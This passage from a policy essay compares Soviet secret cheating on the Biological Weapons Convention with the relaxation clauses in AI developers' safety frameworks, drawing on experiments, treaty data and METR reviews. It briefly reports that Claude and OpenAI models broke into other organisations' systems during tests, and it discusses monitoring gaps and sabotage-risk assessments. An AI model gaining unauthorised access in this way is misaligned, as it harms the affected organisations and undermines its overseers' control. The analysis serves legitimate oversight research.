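
Dividing the payoffs in the worked example between two bodies shows how much this can change. If the military gets the full value of the capability but none of the membership benefits or penalties, it receives 10 from undetected cheating and 4 from detected cheating, or 10 − 6*p* on average. Leaving gives it 4 and complying gives it nothing, so it prefers to cheat unless detection is certain. If the Foreign Ministry gets the membership benefits and bears the penalty and the cost of leaving, but gets no value from the weapons, it receives 3 from complying, an average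 of 3 − 9*p* from cheating, and nothing or less from leaving, so it prefers to comply.

These payoffs add up to the same totals as before, so with free exit a single decision-maker would leave whenever *p* was above 3/5. But neither the military nor the ministry would ever propose leaving. Somebody above them both would have to think of it, know about the program and care about the total payoff. Very few people in the Soviet Union were in a position to do that.

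## What experiments and treaty statistics show about exit options

Laboratory games are the best way to test whether people cheat less in secret when they are allowed to leave openly, because the experimenter can record every choice, including cheating that the other players never discover and that no treaty registry could record. However, the players are mostly students playing for small sums.

### Who leaves when players can

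In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do, yet everyone earns more if all cooperate than if all defect. Orbell, Schwartz-Shea and Simmons (1984), in *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?*, let players in a group version leave the game instead of cooperating or defecting. The other players' choices did not affect those who left.

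The three political scientists expected cooperators to leave the group when given an exit. A defector always earns more by staying than a cooperator does, so a smaller outside payment should be enough to draw the cooperator away. If staying is worth 5 to a defector and 3 to a cooperator, for instance, an exit worth 4 attracts only the cooperator.

Among real players, cooperators left no more often than defectors, and there was some evidence that defectors were more likely to leave. Cooperators were more optimistic about the rest of the group, but Orbell and his colleagues rejected this as the explanation. Their data suggested that the conscience that made people cooperate also made them stay when they would have earned more by leaving.

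This is weak support for easy exit, because a defector who leaves is no longer cheating anybody. But the experiment examined who leaves, not whether having an exit reduces defection. Leaving also protected a player from the others' choices, whereas a government that left the BWC would still be exposed to other countries' weapons.

### Exit and hidden cheating in one game

Wilson and Wu (2016), in *At-Will Relationships*, studied a situation closer to the treaty problem. They paired students at the University of Pittsburgh in a joint venture that earned $5 in a good round and $2 in a bad one, split equally. Each partner secretly chose whether to work, which cost $1. The chance of a good round was 98% if both worked, 50% if one did and 10% if neither did. On average, each player earned $1.47 if both worked and $1.15 if both shirked. If only one worked, the shirker earned an average of $1.75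 and the worker 75 cents.

The partners saw whether each round had succeeded but not what the other had chosen. After each round, the venture had a four in five chance of continuing. In most versions, either partner could end the venture, after which both received a fixed sum per round. Wilson and Wu varied that sum from 75 cents to $1.35.

The table, calculated from the rates that Wilson and Wu report, shows what players chose while their partnerships lasted. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

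| Payment per round after leaving | Cooperated | Cheated secretly | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | 42% | 58% | – |
| $0.75 | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| $0.85 | 55% | 44% | 1% |
| $0.95 | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| $1.05 | 58% | 36% | 5% |
| $1.15 | 53% | 42% | 5% |
| $1.25 | 59% | 35% | 6% |
| $1.35 | 52% | 42% | 7% |

Secret cheating was less common in every version with an exit. Some of the difference could arise because bad partnerships ended early and dropped out of the count, but that can't explain the difference in the first round, when every partnership was new. In that round, 48.5% of players cooperated without an exit and 62.6% with one. The most striking result, in the row for 95 cents, comes from a single session with 16 people.

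When players chose not to cooperate, they left only 2% to 15% of the time and otherwise defected in secret. The option to leave seems to have worked mainly as a threat, because a player who cheated risked losing a partner.

That threat works only if the partner notices the shirking. In the experiment, a failed round was 25 times as likely when one partner had shirked as when both had worked, and players learned the result immediately. The BWC's members had no such regular signal of cheating, so an American threat to leave might have done much less to deter it.

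Wilson and Wu also varied who gained from a break-up, with 27 to 29 players in each version:

- When the player who left received $1.25 and the abandoned partner 75 cents, most players left at the first opportunity.
- When the player who left received $1.25 and the abandoned partner $1.35, far fewer left than in comparable versions with equal payments. Players made much more use of secret defection instead, and those who started defecting were less likely to return to cooperation.
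- When an arbitrator gave $1.25 to whichever partner had been more cooperative and 75 cents to the other, cooperation was very high and few partnerships broke up.

The second result is the closest these experiments come to direct evidence that penalising exit encourages hidden cheating. However, the players were often punishing a partner they suspected, which was not Moscow's motive. The arbitrator resembles Goldschmidt's proposal to penalise withdrawal only by proven violators. Arbitration worked well in the laboratory, but a real arbitrator would first have to find out who had cheated.

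### When easier exit does not improve behaviour

Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2017), in *Better stuck together or free to go?*, got a less favourable result from a similar game. They ran it with 316 people in Jena, Germany, for 32 rounds. In each round, players first chose between a joint project and one of their own, and learned which their partner had chosen. They then secretly decided how much effort to make, from 0 to 10. More effort raised the chance of success but did not guarantee it.

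One version of the experiment did not let players leave the group. The other four let them leave, and come back, in any round. The reward for working alone rose steadily across these four versions, from nothing to the equivalent of four free units of effort.

As leaving became easier, the share of rounds in which both partners took part in the joint project fell from 98% to 87%, 63% and then 30%. Behaviour inside the joint projects did not improve, and average earnings there stayed between 7.9 and 8.2 points in all five versions, with no significant differences. Overall earnings fell from 7.9 points to a little over 7 because people who worked alone usually did worse.

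Many players left because of a misplaced fear that their partner would leave. When they left, their estimates of the chance that their partner would stay were 20 to 29 percentage points too low. An easy exit can therefore weaken an agreement even when cheating doesn't increase, because members start to worry about being the last to leave.

In Wilson and Wu's game, one partner's departure ended the venture for both, whereas in Gaudeul and colleagues' game, the other partner could carry on alone and the one who had left could return. The BWC is more like the second game, since a withdrawal leaves the treaty in force for everyone else. The second game's weaker result is therefore more relevant, though neither game included a weapon that is more valuable when it is secret.

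### Paying to leave unnoticed

In both of those games the partner learned about an exit at once, as treaty members do. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, studied exits that nobody else would notice. They gave one student $10 to divide with an anonymous stranger who had no say. After the student had decided how to divide it, but before the stranger heard anything, they let the student exit with $9 instead. The stranger would then get nothing and never learn that there had been money to share.

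Students who cared only about money, whether their own or the stranger's, had no reason to accept the $9. A selfish student could keep the whole $10, and a generous one could keep $9 and give the stranger $1. Yet 20 of 61 students took the $9, including 17 of the 43 who had intended to give something.

Dana and his colleagues then had another 24 students make the same division, knowing that the stranger would never find out where any money came from. Since the stranger would stay uninformed either way, these students had little reason to pay to leave. Only one did, compared with 9 of 21 in a repeat of the original version.

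These students had no commitment to break, and the amounts were tiny, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about arms control. It does suggest that people will pay to avoid disappointing someone else's expectations, and that they value an exit for its privacy. A withdrawal notice offers no such privacy, because everyone learns of it at once. In *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?*, Li and Cox studied a game about repaying trust and found that more players betrayed a partner when the betrayal was obscured than when it was revealed, although the money at stake was the same.

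### The measured cost of leaving a treaty

Treaty records cover real governments with real interests, but only their public actions. In *Damaged Relations* (2023), Schmidt used these records to measure how other countries treat a government that leaves a treaty. The data cover 2,579 multilateral treaties in the United Nations' register between 1945 and 2010, with 74,255 ratifications. Governments left on their own initiative, while others stayed, only 572 times. Schmidt focused on the 222 cases in which a government was the first to leave, because one departure can prompt others.

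Schmidt compared members of the abandoned treaty with similar non-members before and after each withdrawal. The non-members resembled the members in trade, power, form of government and past cooperation with the country that left. For every country and year, Schmidt counted new ratifications of treaties that the departing government had already joined. If the counts followed similar trends in both groups until the withdrawal and then diverged, the withdrawal was probably the cause.

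Over the seven years from a country's withdrawal, the remaining members of the abandoned treaty joined 7.9% fewer treaties with that country, relative to the comparison group. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. Non-members did not change their behaviour, and the members' ratifications had not been falling before the withdrawal.

Governments therefore lose something by leaving even when they follow the rules. In all but two of the 222 cases, the timing matched the treaty's withdrawal clause. Helfer had expected a government to lose little standing if it seldom left treaties and explained its reasons. He seems to have been right about onlookers but to have underestimated how much standing a government loses with the treaty's other members.

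This estimate is the best available figure for *k*, the penalty for leaving in the worked example, but it is hard to apply to the Soviet Union. Only nine of the 222 withdrawals were from security treaties. The effect was larger when a major power left and when the treaty had at least 20 members, and both conditions would have applied to a Soviet withdrawal from the BWC. But the effect was weaker between about 1960 and 1980, when Moscow made its choice. Counting ratifications also leaves out much of what Brezhnev wanted from the West, such as credit and grain.

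The figure probably understates the consequences that the governments that stayed would have faced if they had left. A government is more likely to leave when it expects a mild reaction, so the 222 cases over-represent exits with mild consequences.

More importantly, Schmidt did not measure the penalty for exposure, which a government would weigh against this cost. The study covers only open behaviour because, as Schmidt acknowledges, the register does not record governments that quietly stop complying.

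### Suspending rights and raising tariffs

Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss (2011) examined a different kind of lawful exit in *Emergency and Escape*. Several human rights treaties have an escape clause that lets a government suspend some civil liberties in a public emergency if it notifies the other members. They collected the notices sent worldwide from 1976 to 2007, along with data on states of emergency, so they could also identify governments that declared an emergency without sending a notice.

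Some human rights treaties let governments suspend certain rights during an emergency if they give formal notice. "Emergency and Escape," a 2011 study of these suspensions, found that governments that answer to voters and independent courts were the most likely to give notice. Doing so gives them time and legal cover at home while they deal with the crisis. A dictator who faces neither elections nor independent judges has less need for that cover and can detain people without telling the United Nations.

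Even this design captures hidden violations only in part. A missing notice shows that a government skipped the procedure, but it does not show what the police did. A government that gives notice can also be hiding abuse. These treaties forbid torture even in an emergency, so no notice can make it lawful, but a government can lawfully suspend the right of assembly while secretly torturing prisoners.

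In *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (2008), Kucik and Reinhardt tested whether flexibility makes governments more willing to commit to free trade. World trade rules let a country impose duties on goods that foreign firms "dump" at unfairly low prices, but only a country with its own antidumping law can readily use this option. Kucik and Reinhardt found that countries with such laws were more likely to join the World Trade Organization, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice.

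The last finding matters because it covers behaviour as well as promises. It supports the theory that governments promise more when they have a way to cope with sudden pressure. But tariffs are public, so the finding cannot show whether flexibility reduces secret cheating.

### Why lawful exits attract the wrong governments for the test

The human rights study points to the general problem that governments choose whether to use a lawful exit, and those that do may be the least inclined to cheat. Helfer notes that a government that announces its withdrawal and accepts scrutiny, when it could probably shirk in secret, shows a kind of respect for the rules. Bang-Jensen, in *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, also argues that a state's characteristics, including political trust, influence how readily it leaves.

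An invented example shows how this could badly mislead a researcher. Suppose 100 governments want to be rid of a commitment. Fifty would never cheat, and the other 50 will cheat secretly whatever the exit terms are. The treaty then gains an easy exit, and 30 of the honest governments use it. The exit has prevented no cheating, and the treaty has lost 30 members that would have complied. But the public record contains 30 lawful withdrawals and perhaps two or three exposed violations, so a researcher could naturally conclude that governments with a way out use it instead of cheating.

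Laboratory evidence does not settle whether people who leave are usually the honest ones. Orbell and his colleagues found some evidence that defectors were more willing to leave. In the Jena experiment, players who believed they were working harder than their partner were more likely to leave. People may leave because they want to stop contributing or because they suspect that others have already stopped.

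Helfer reports that in a random sample of 142 treaties, 60% had an exit clause, while more than half of the security agreements had none. That is enough variety to compare treaties with and without exit clauses, but a second difficulty is that negotiators choose the exit terms. They may insist on a way out when they already distrust each other, and treaties between distrustful governments may see more cheating for that reason alone.

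### A study that would answer the question

A better experiment would give players the choice Moscow had between complying, leaving openly and cheating in secret. A forbidden gain would be worth more while nobody else knew about it, and one player's exit would not automatically release the others from their commitment. The experimenter would randomly assign the penalty for leaving and the chance of detection, which removes the selection problem, and would record all cheating, including any that the other players missed.

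The experimenter would also have to test at least three chances of detection: 50%, 63% and 80%. With the payoffs from the first worked example, making exit free should change nothing at 50%, replace cheating with leaving at 63% and replace compliance with leaving at 80%. An experimenter who tested only 63% would conclude that easy exit works, and one who tested only 80% would conclude that it only does harm. The experiment could also let one player run the secret project while another decides whether to give notice, since the Soviet military and Foreign Ministry had divided responsibilities of this kind.

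The experiments would still test students rather than governments, so researchers also need field evidence. Ideally, they would study a treaty whose exit terms changed for reasons unrelated to any member's plans, and measure members' true conduct before and after the change. Pollution treaties are the most promising candidates, because instruments can detect some banned gases in the atmosphere whether or not a government reports them. Biological weapons treaties are among the least promising, because researchers would need inspections at randomly chosen sites or the complete archives of many governments, including those that nobody suspects.

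## Relaxation clauses in AI developers' safety frameworks

AI companies often rewrite their safety commitments, whereas the exit terms of treaties seldom change. The companies publish these commitments in *safety frameworks*, policies that state which safeguards a developer will apply at each level of model capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development and plans for revising the policy among the features that these frameworks share. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written a *relaxation clause*, a passage that lets the developer weaken a safeguard under stated conditions. A developer with such a clause can keep the safeguard, weaken it openly or weaken it in secret, which is much the same choice that Moscow had.

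### What the clauses allow

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the most detailed rules. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since 8 July, as the current one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) leaves room for relaxation in three places:

- The strictest safeguards are recommendations to the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Once it has a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its researchers or double the pace of AI progress, it promises to delay development until its safeguards are adequate in only two situations. Either it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk. In the first situation, the promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
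- Anthropic may go ahead despite a high level of risk across the industry because its own models add little to that risk. If this argument plays a major role, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy cannot approve the decision alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to choose the board, must also approve, and Anthropic's risk report must explain the comparison with competitors.
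- Anthropic must either keep the safeguards that it describes in its risk reports or report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report.

The third passage matters most for unannounced cuts to safeguards because it covers ordinary ones and needs no trigger. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each one can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If the company weakened a safeguard just after that date, the public might not hear of it for about seven months, and Anthropic would still have kept to its policy. The BWC, by contrast, requires members to give three months' notice before withdrawing.

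Protection against ordinary chemical and biological misuse is firmer. Anthropic promises to keep measures at least as strong as the present ones, whatever its competitors do. But it can rewrite the policy if the board approves the changes after consulting the Trust, and it must publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, added its clause in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Under the framework, OpenAI's leaders make the decision. They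 can accept or reject the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but the April 2025 version appears to have still been in force in early December.

Google DeepMind's clause is the loosest of the three. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. An internal governance body decides whether the case for releasing a model is adequate. The passage set no test for how far competitors must fall short and included no commitment to announce a relaxation. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework, so this wording is only a rough guide to its rules in December 2026.

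All three clauses depend on what competitors do. Each developer judges for itself whether the conditions are met, as each state does when withdrawing from the BWC. OpenAI's clause is the easiest for outsiders to check, because it applies only if another company has released a product.

### Relaxations that developers announced

The largest announced relaxation came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its whole Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 and dropped its unconditional promise not to proceed without adequate safeguards. In the first version, from 2023, the company had promised to pause development if it could not put such safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as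 a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable.

Anthropic's reason was that a single developer cannot control the total risk. If it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the world might become less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It changed the rule in advance, in case a competitor cut its safeguards, rather than using an exception to respond to one that already had.

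The change damaged trust in the company. Firstpost reported that Anthropic had weakened one of its cornerstone safety pledges. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, subtitled his critique, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, "A Matter of Trust", and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Eight months later, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode still included the change in a list of nine complaints about the company. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also listed costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety, such as strong safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic still filed to sell its shares to the public that October, so the commercial damage was probably modest.

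OpenAI drew criticism just for introducing its clause. Fortune (2025) reported objections to the clause and to OpenAI's decision to make it voluntary to test a model's ability to spread disinformation. OpenAI answered the charge of a race to the bottom through the clause's conditions, especially the promise to stay more protective than the developer that had cut its safeguards. The company does not appear to have announced any use of the clause since.

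Developers are much more willing to announce stricter safeguards than looser ones. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). In August, OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). Developers get credit for such announcements, so a list of announced changes will make them look stricter than a list of all changes would.

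### Changes to the text with little notice

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote about its third level of security. The earlier text had excused the company from defending its models against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new text excused it from defending against any sophisticated insider and any insider compromised by a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and declared that its security met that level.

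Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued in the policy's change log that the main danger at this level was many people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the safeguards than through theft. On this view, the few employees able to steal a model would not change the risk much. That argument may be right, but the timing was poor, because a company that narrows a standard just before having to meet it looks as if it could not meet the old one. But Anthropic made the change openly, recording it in the log and publishing a marked-up copy of the policy.

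Version 3.4, from July 2026, also narrowed some duties. Anthropic had previously promised to share complete risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance, and now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. It explained that some details were too sensitive to circulate as the company grew. It also revised the threshold for automated research, above which a model counts as highly capable. Under the new wording, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors keep the overall pace of progress constant. Anthropic reasoned that this trend might well continue without accelerating.

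The Soviet Union could not amend the BWC alone, whereas a developer can change its own framework whenever its board agrees. This gives the developer less need to cheat in secret, but it also weakens the commitment, because the developer can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first.

### Alleged departures while the text stood

When a developer's conduct falls short of its published framework, the case may be one of error, understatement or concealment. A developer in error did not know about the shortfall. One that understated it knew the facts but described them more favourably than the evidence supported. One that concealed it knew that a safeguard was weaker than it had claimed and kept this from the public.

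The best-documented lapses were mistakes. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, had a gap in its coverage for eleven months. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, the company had not noticed the gap earlier, and once it did, it revised its past assessment of the risk from chemical and biological misuse upward. Among the other lapses Anthropic admitted in the same report, Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists a case of unrestricted, unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources, and a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developer did not want.

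Anthropic's search for security incidents shows that a company can miss its own lapses even when it looks for them. In July 2026 it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across the set in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

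The evidence of understatement comes mainly from METR, which has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In May METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In March it had described a similar revision to an assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work (METR, 2026). Anthropic has thus usually responded to such criticism by changing the report.

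Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The omission gave the public too favourable a picture, though leaving out sensitive detail is not necessarily deceptive.

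In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research one week before that date. On 10 November, the company stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. If the models had crossed it by 15 July, Anthropic recognised the crossing almost four months late. Such a delay matters because the strongest promises in Anthropic's policy apply only to models that have crossed the threshold. A developer can therefore avoid a safeguard without removing it from its policy, by being slow to conclude that the safeguard is due.

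Developers can also understate problems outside their safety frameworks. Calvin's list includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. The company later retreated from the letter, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

The main allegation against OpenAI came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its framework, and with it Californian law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity abilities as High. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, had pointed out that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the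 wording was ambiguous, that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied with the law. OpenAI had published the rating itself, so this looks more like a convenient interpretation than concealment.

None of these cases shows a developer knowingly weakening a safeguard and hiding it. This is weak evidence that no developer has done so, since successful concealment would leave no public record. The cases also don't allow a fair comparison between companies. Most of the documented lapses are Anthropic's, but Anthropic publishes long risk reports and has let METR examine them, and a developer that published less would seem to have a better record.

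### What a developer gains by hiding a cut

The main reason to cut safeguards is their expense. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. The breach was an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. A company short of computing power would gain a lot by dropping such a safeguard, but it would save the same amount whether or not it told anyone. Secrecy therefore looks much less valuable here than it was for Soviet biological weapons.

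Developers have some reason to weaken safeguards in secret, because their clauses depend on one another. If Anthropic released a high-risk model and announced that it had weakened the safeguards, OpenAI could cite the announcement to justify using its own clause. If OpenAI announced that it had weakened its safeguards, Anthropic would no longer have strong evidence that all its competitors were careful, and its promise to match them would lapse. A developer that weakens its safeguards in secret keeps its rivals bound by their promises, so they maintain safeguards that it has dropped. The Soviet Union wanted to keep the United States bound by the BWC for a similar reason. An announcement might also show criminals where to attack, so even an honest developer has some reason to be vague.

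The benefits of being thought careful are larger. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that customers and the media sometimes reward such practices too. A good reputation also helps a company influence legislation. As with Moscow's standing during détente, announcing a cut in safety practices puts some of these benefits at risk immediately, while hiding the cut does so only if it is discovered.

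The worked example for treaties can be adapted, again with invented numbers, to show what the choice depends on. Suppose that cutting a safeguard is worth 4 to a developer, whether or not anyone knows. Being thought compliant is worth 3, and a developer caught hiding the cut loses that benefit and a further 6. If *p* is the probability of exposure, hiding the cut is worth 7 − 9*p* on average, while keeping the safeguard is worth 3.

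- Suppose an announcement costs the developer its whole reputation for compliance and another 2 in lost goodwill. An announced cut is then worth 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than keeping the safeguard, so the developer never uses the clause. It hides the cut if *p* is below 4/9 and keeps the safeguard if *p* is higher.
- Suppose instead that the public is forgiving, so the developer keeps two-thirds of the benefit and loses only another 1. An announced cut is then worth 4 + 2 − 1 = 5. The developer hides the cut if *p* is below 2/9 and announces it if *p* is higher.

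A forgiving public thus leads the developer to drop a safeguard openly instead of secretly when the chance of exposure is between 2/9 and 4/9. Above 4/9, a forgiving public does harm, because the developer openly drops a safeguard it would otherwise have kept. Below 2/9, a forgiving public makes no difference.

A developer can also cut safeguards that are not in its framework without using a relaxation clause. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and the company was still working on a framework to codify the practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes its containment, monitoring and disclosure of incidents. Such posts tell the public about current practice, but until a practice is in the framework, OpenAI could abandon it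 without departing from the framework's text.

### How a hidden cut could come to light

Employees are the most likely source of a leak about weakened safeguards. Soviet secrecy held until Vladimir Pasechnik defected, at great personal risk, while an engineer at an AI company can resign and find similar work nearby. Anthropic's policy lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously, forbids retaliation and gives the board a summary every quarter. It also bars the company from using non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. However, Anthropic says only that it *may* tell the public about a confirmed serious breach. Employees also can't report a change they don't know about. A change to one classifier might involve only a handful of engineers, and most of the others would have no reason to notice.

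Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, can look for what employees miss or keep quiet about. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. A company that wanted to hide something could also try to keep it outside the agreed scope.

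METR's experience in the autumn shows how much the terms matter. For their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. METR saw far more for its November study, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that this information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers that the redactions existed.

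Coe and Vaynman described the same conflict between inspection and secrecy in arms control. METR's arrangement partly solves it, because the evaluators can see the secrets and publish only their judgement. But readers have to trust that judgement, because they cannot check it.

Auditors are the newest safeguard. On 3 December 2026 Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had voluntarily agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards. Anthropic already promises a yearly outside review of whether it has followed its own policy, but that review doesn't cover whether the safeguards work, so the auditor could confirm that the right people had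 signed a risk report without learning that a classifier had a gap.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, protects employees who report serious dangers, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Such a fine is small for these companies, but a public finding that one had lied about safety would probably do it far more harm.

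SB 53 covers only the framework that a developer publishes to comply with it. Anthropic uses a separate document for this, which Calvin complains is weaker than the company's main policy and contains no binding rules on models that Anthropic uses internally. Amodei defends the separate document as a source of flexibility. OpenAI says its similar document covers models it has released and, in some cases, internal ones that might get around human oversight. A developer that secretly weakened or removed a safeguard found only in its voluntary policy might therefore break a promise without breaking this part of the law, although a false public statement about it could still be illegal.

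There is no good estimate of how likely exposure is. The known lapses suggest that it can be slow. Anthropic's classifier gap lasted eleven months, and its January incident took about seven months to surface, although nobody was hiding either of them. A safeguard cut deliberately could take longer to discover, because the people responsible could choose what to write down and what to show evaluators. The speed of exposure matters more here than it did for Moscow, which needed to keep its secret for years. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a developer that skipped a safeguard might have retired the model before anyone found out. However, embedded evaluators, who had barely started work by December 2026, should make exposure more likely.

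### Where the comparison with Moscow breaks down

The Soviet Union decided to violate the BWC before signing it. There is no evidence that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind adopted a safety framework while secretly planning to ignore it. A developer is more likely to start breaking its framework gradually. A team under pressure to release a model might shorten a test or postpone a monitoring system, and its managers might then be embarrassed to admit it. Withdrawal clauses are meant for parties in roughly this position, so a relaxation clause has a better chance of working than the BWC's withdrawal clause had in 1972.

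A developer that secretly broke its safety framework would have less to hide than Moscow did. The Soviet weapons program depended on tens of thousands of people and dozens of sites. A developer sells its models openly and would need to hide only an omission, such as a test that nobody ran, which leaves little physical evidence. But AI companies keep detailed digital records that evaluators can search. Courts can also order companies to produce those records, a risk Soviet leaders did not face.

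A developer could also admit past deception more easily than Soviet officials could by 1990, because it publishes a new risk report every few months and could disclose a lapse in one without much drama. But each report that omits the lapse makes it harder to admit later, so the developer benefits from this only if it admits the lapse early.

### Which observations would settle the matter

The relaxation clauses can plausibly be read in two ways. The hopeful reading is that a developer that can weaken a safeguard within the rules has no need to deceive anyone, so it will announce the change and explain it. The other is that announcing the change would still damage trust so much, and give rivals such a good excuse to follow, that the developer will prefer to say nothing.

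| Evidence | If the clause removes the need to hide | If hiding still pays |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of announcements | Soon after the developer weakens a safeguard, or before | Mostly after a leak, an incident or an evaluator's question |
| What evaluators find in internal records | Cuts that the developer has announced, and errors that nobody had noticed | Cuts that managers knew about and left out of published reports |
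| Change after a developer adopts a clause | Hidden cuts become rarer | Hidden cuts stay as common, and the clause goes unused |
| Response to harsh criticism of an announced cut | The developer goes on announcing cuts | Announcements stop, but safeguards continue to weaken |

The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic disclosed the classifier gap and several other embarrassing lapses in its own report, which favours the hopeful reading. But most of these lapses were errors or isolated incidents, which are easier to admit than a deliberate decision to save money. The public report also made Anthropic's monitoring look stronger than it seemed to METR from the withheld examples, which fits the less hopeful reading somewhat better.

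OpenAI has apparently not used its clause, which fits either reading, but it may also simply not have wanted to relax anything on those grounds. A better test will come when a competitor clearly releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. OpenAI could then relax its own safeguards under the clause, and evaluators could compare what it announced with what it did.

The most useful fact for an evaluator to establish would be when a manager first knew that a safeguard was weaker than its published description. The clause would seem to be working if the developer usually announced the weakness within a few weeks of that date, but not if months usually passed and the announcement came only after an outsider had started asking. Evaluators would need to choose the safeguards they examine at random, since a company with something to hide would otherwise steer them away from the weak ones, much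 as Soviet officials steered their visitors in 1991.
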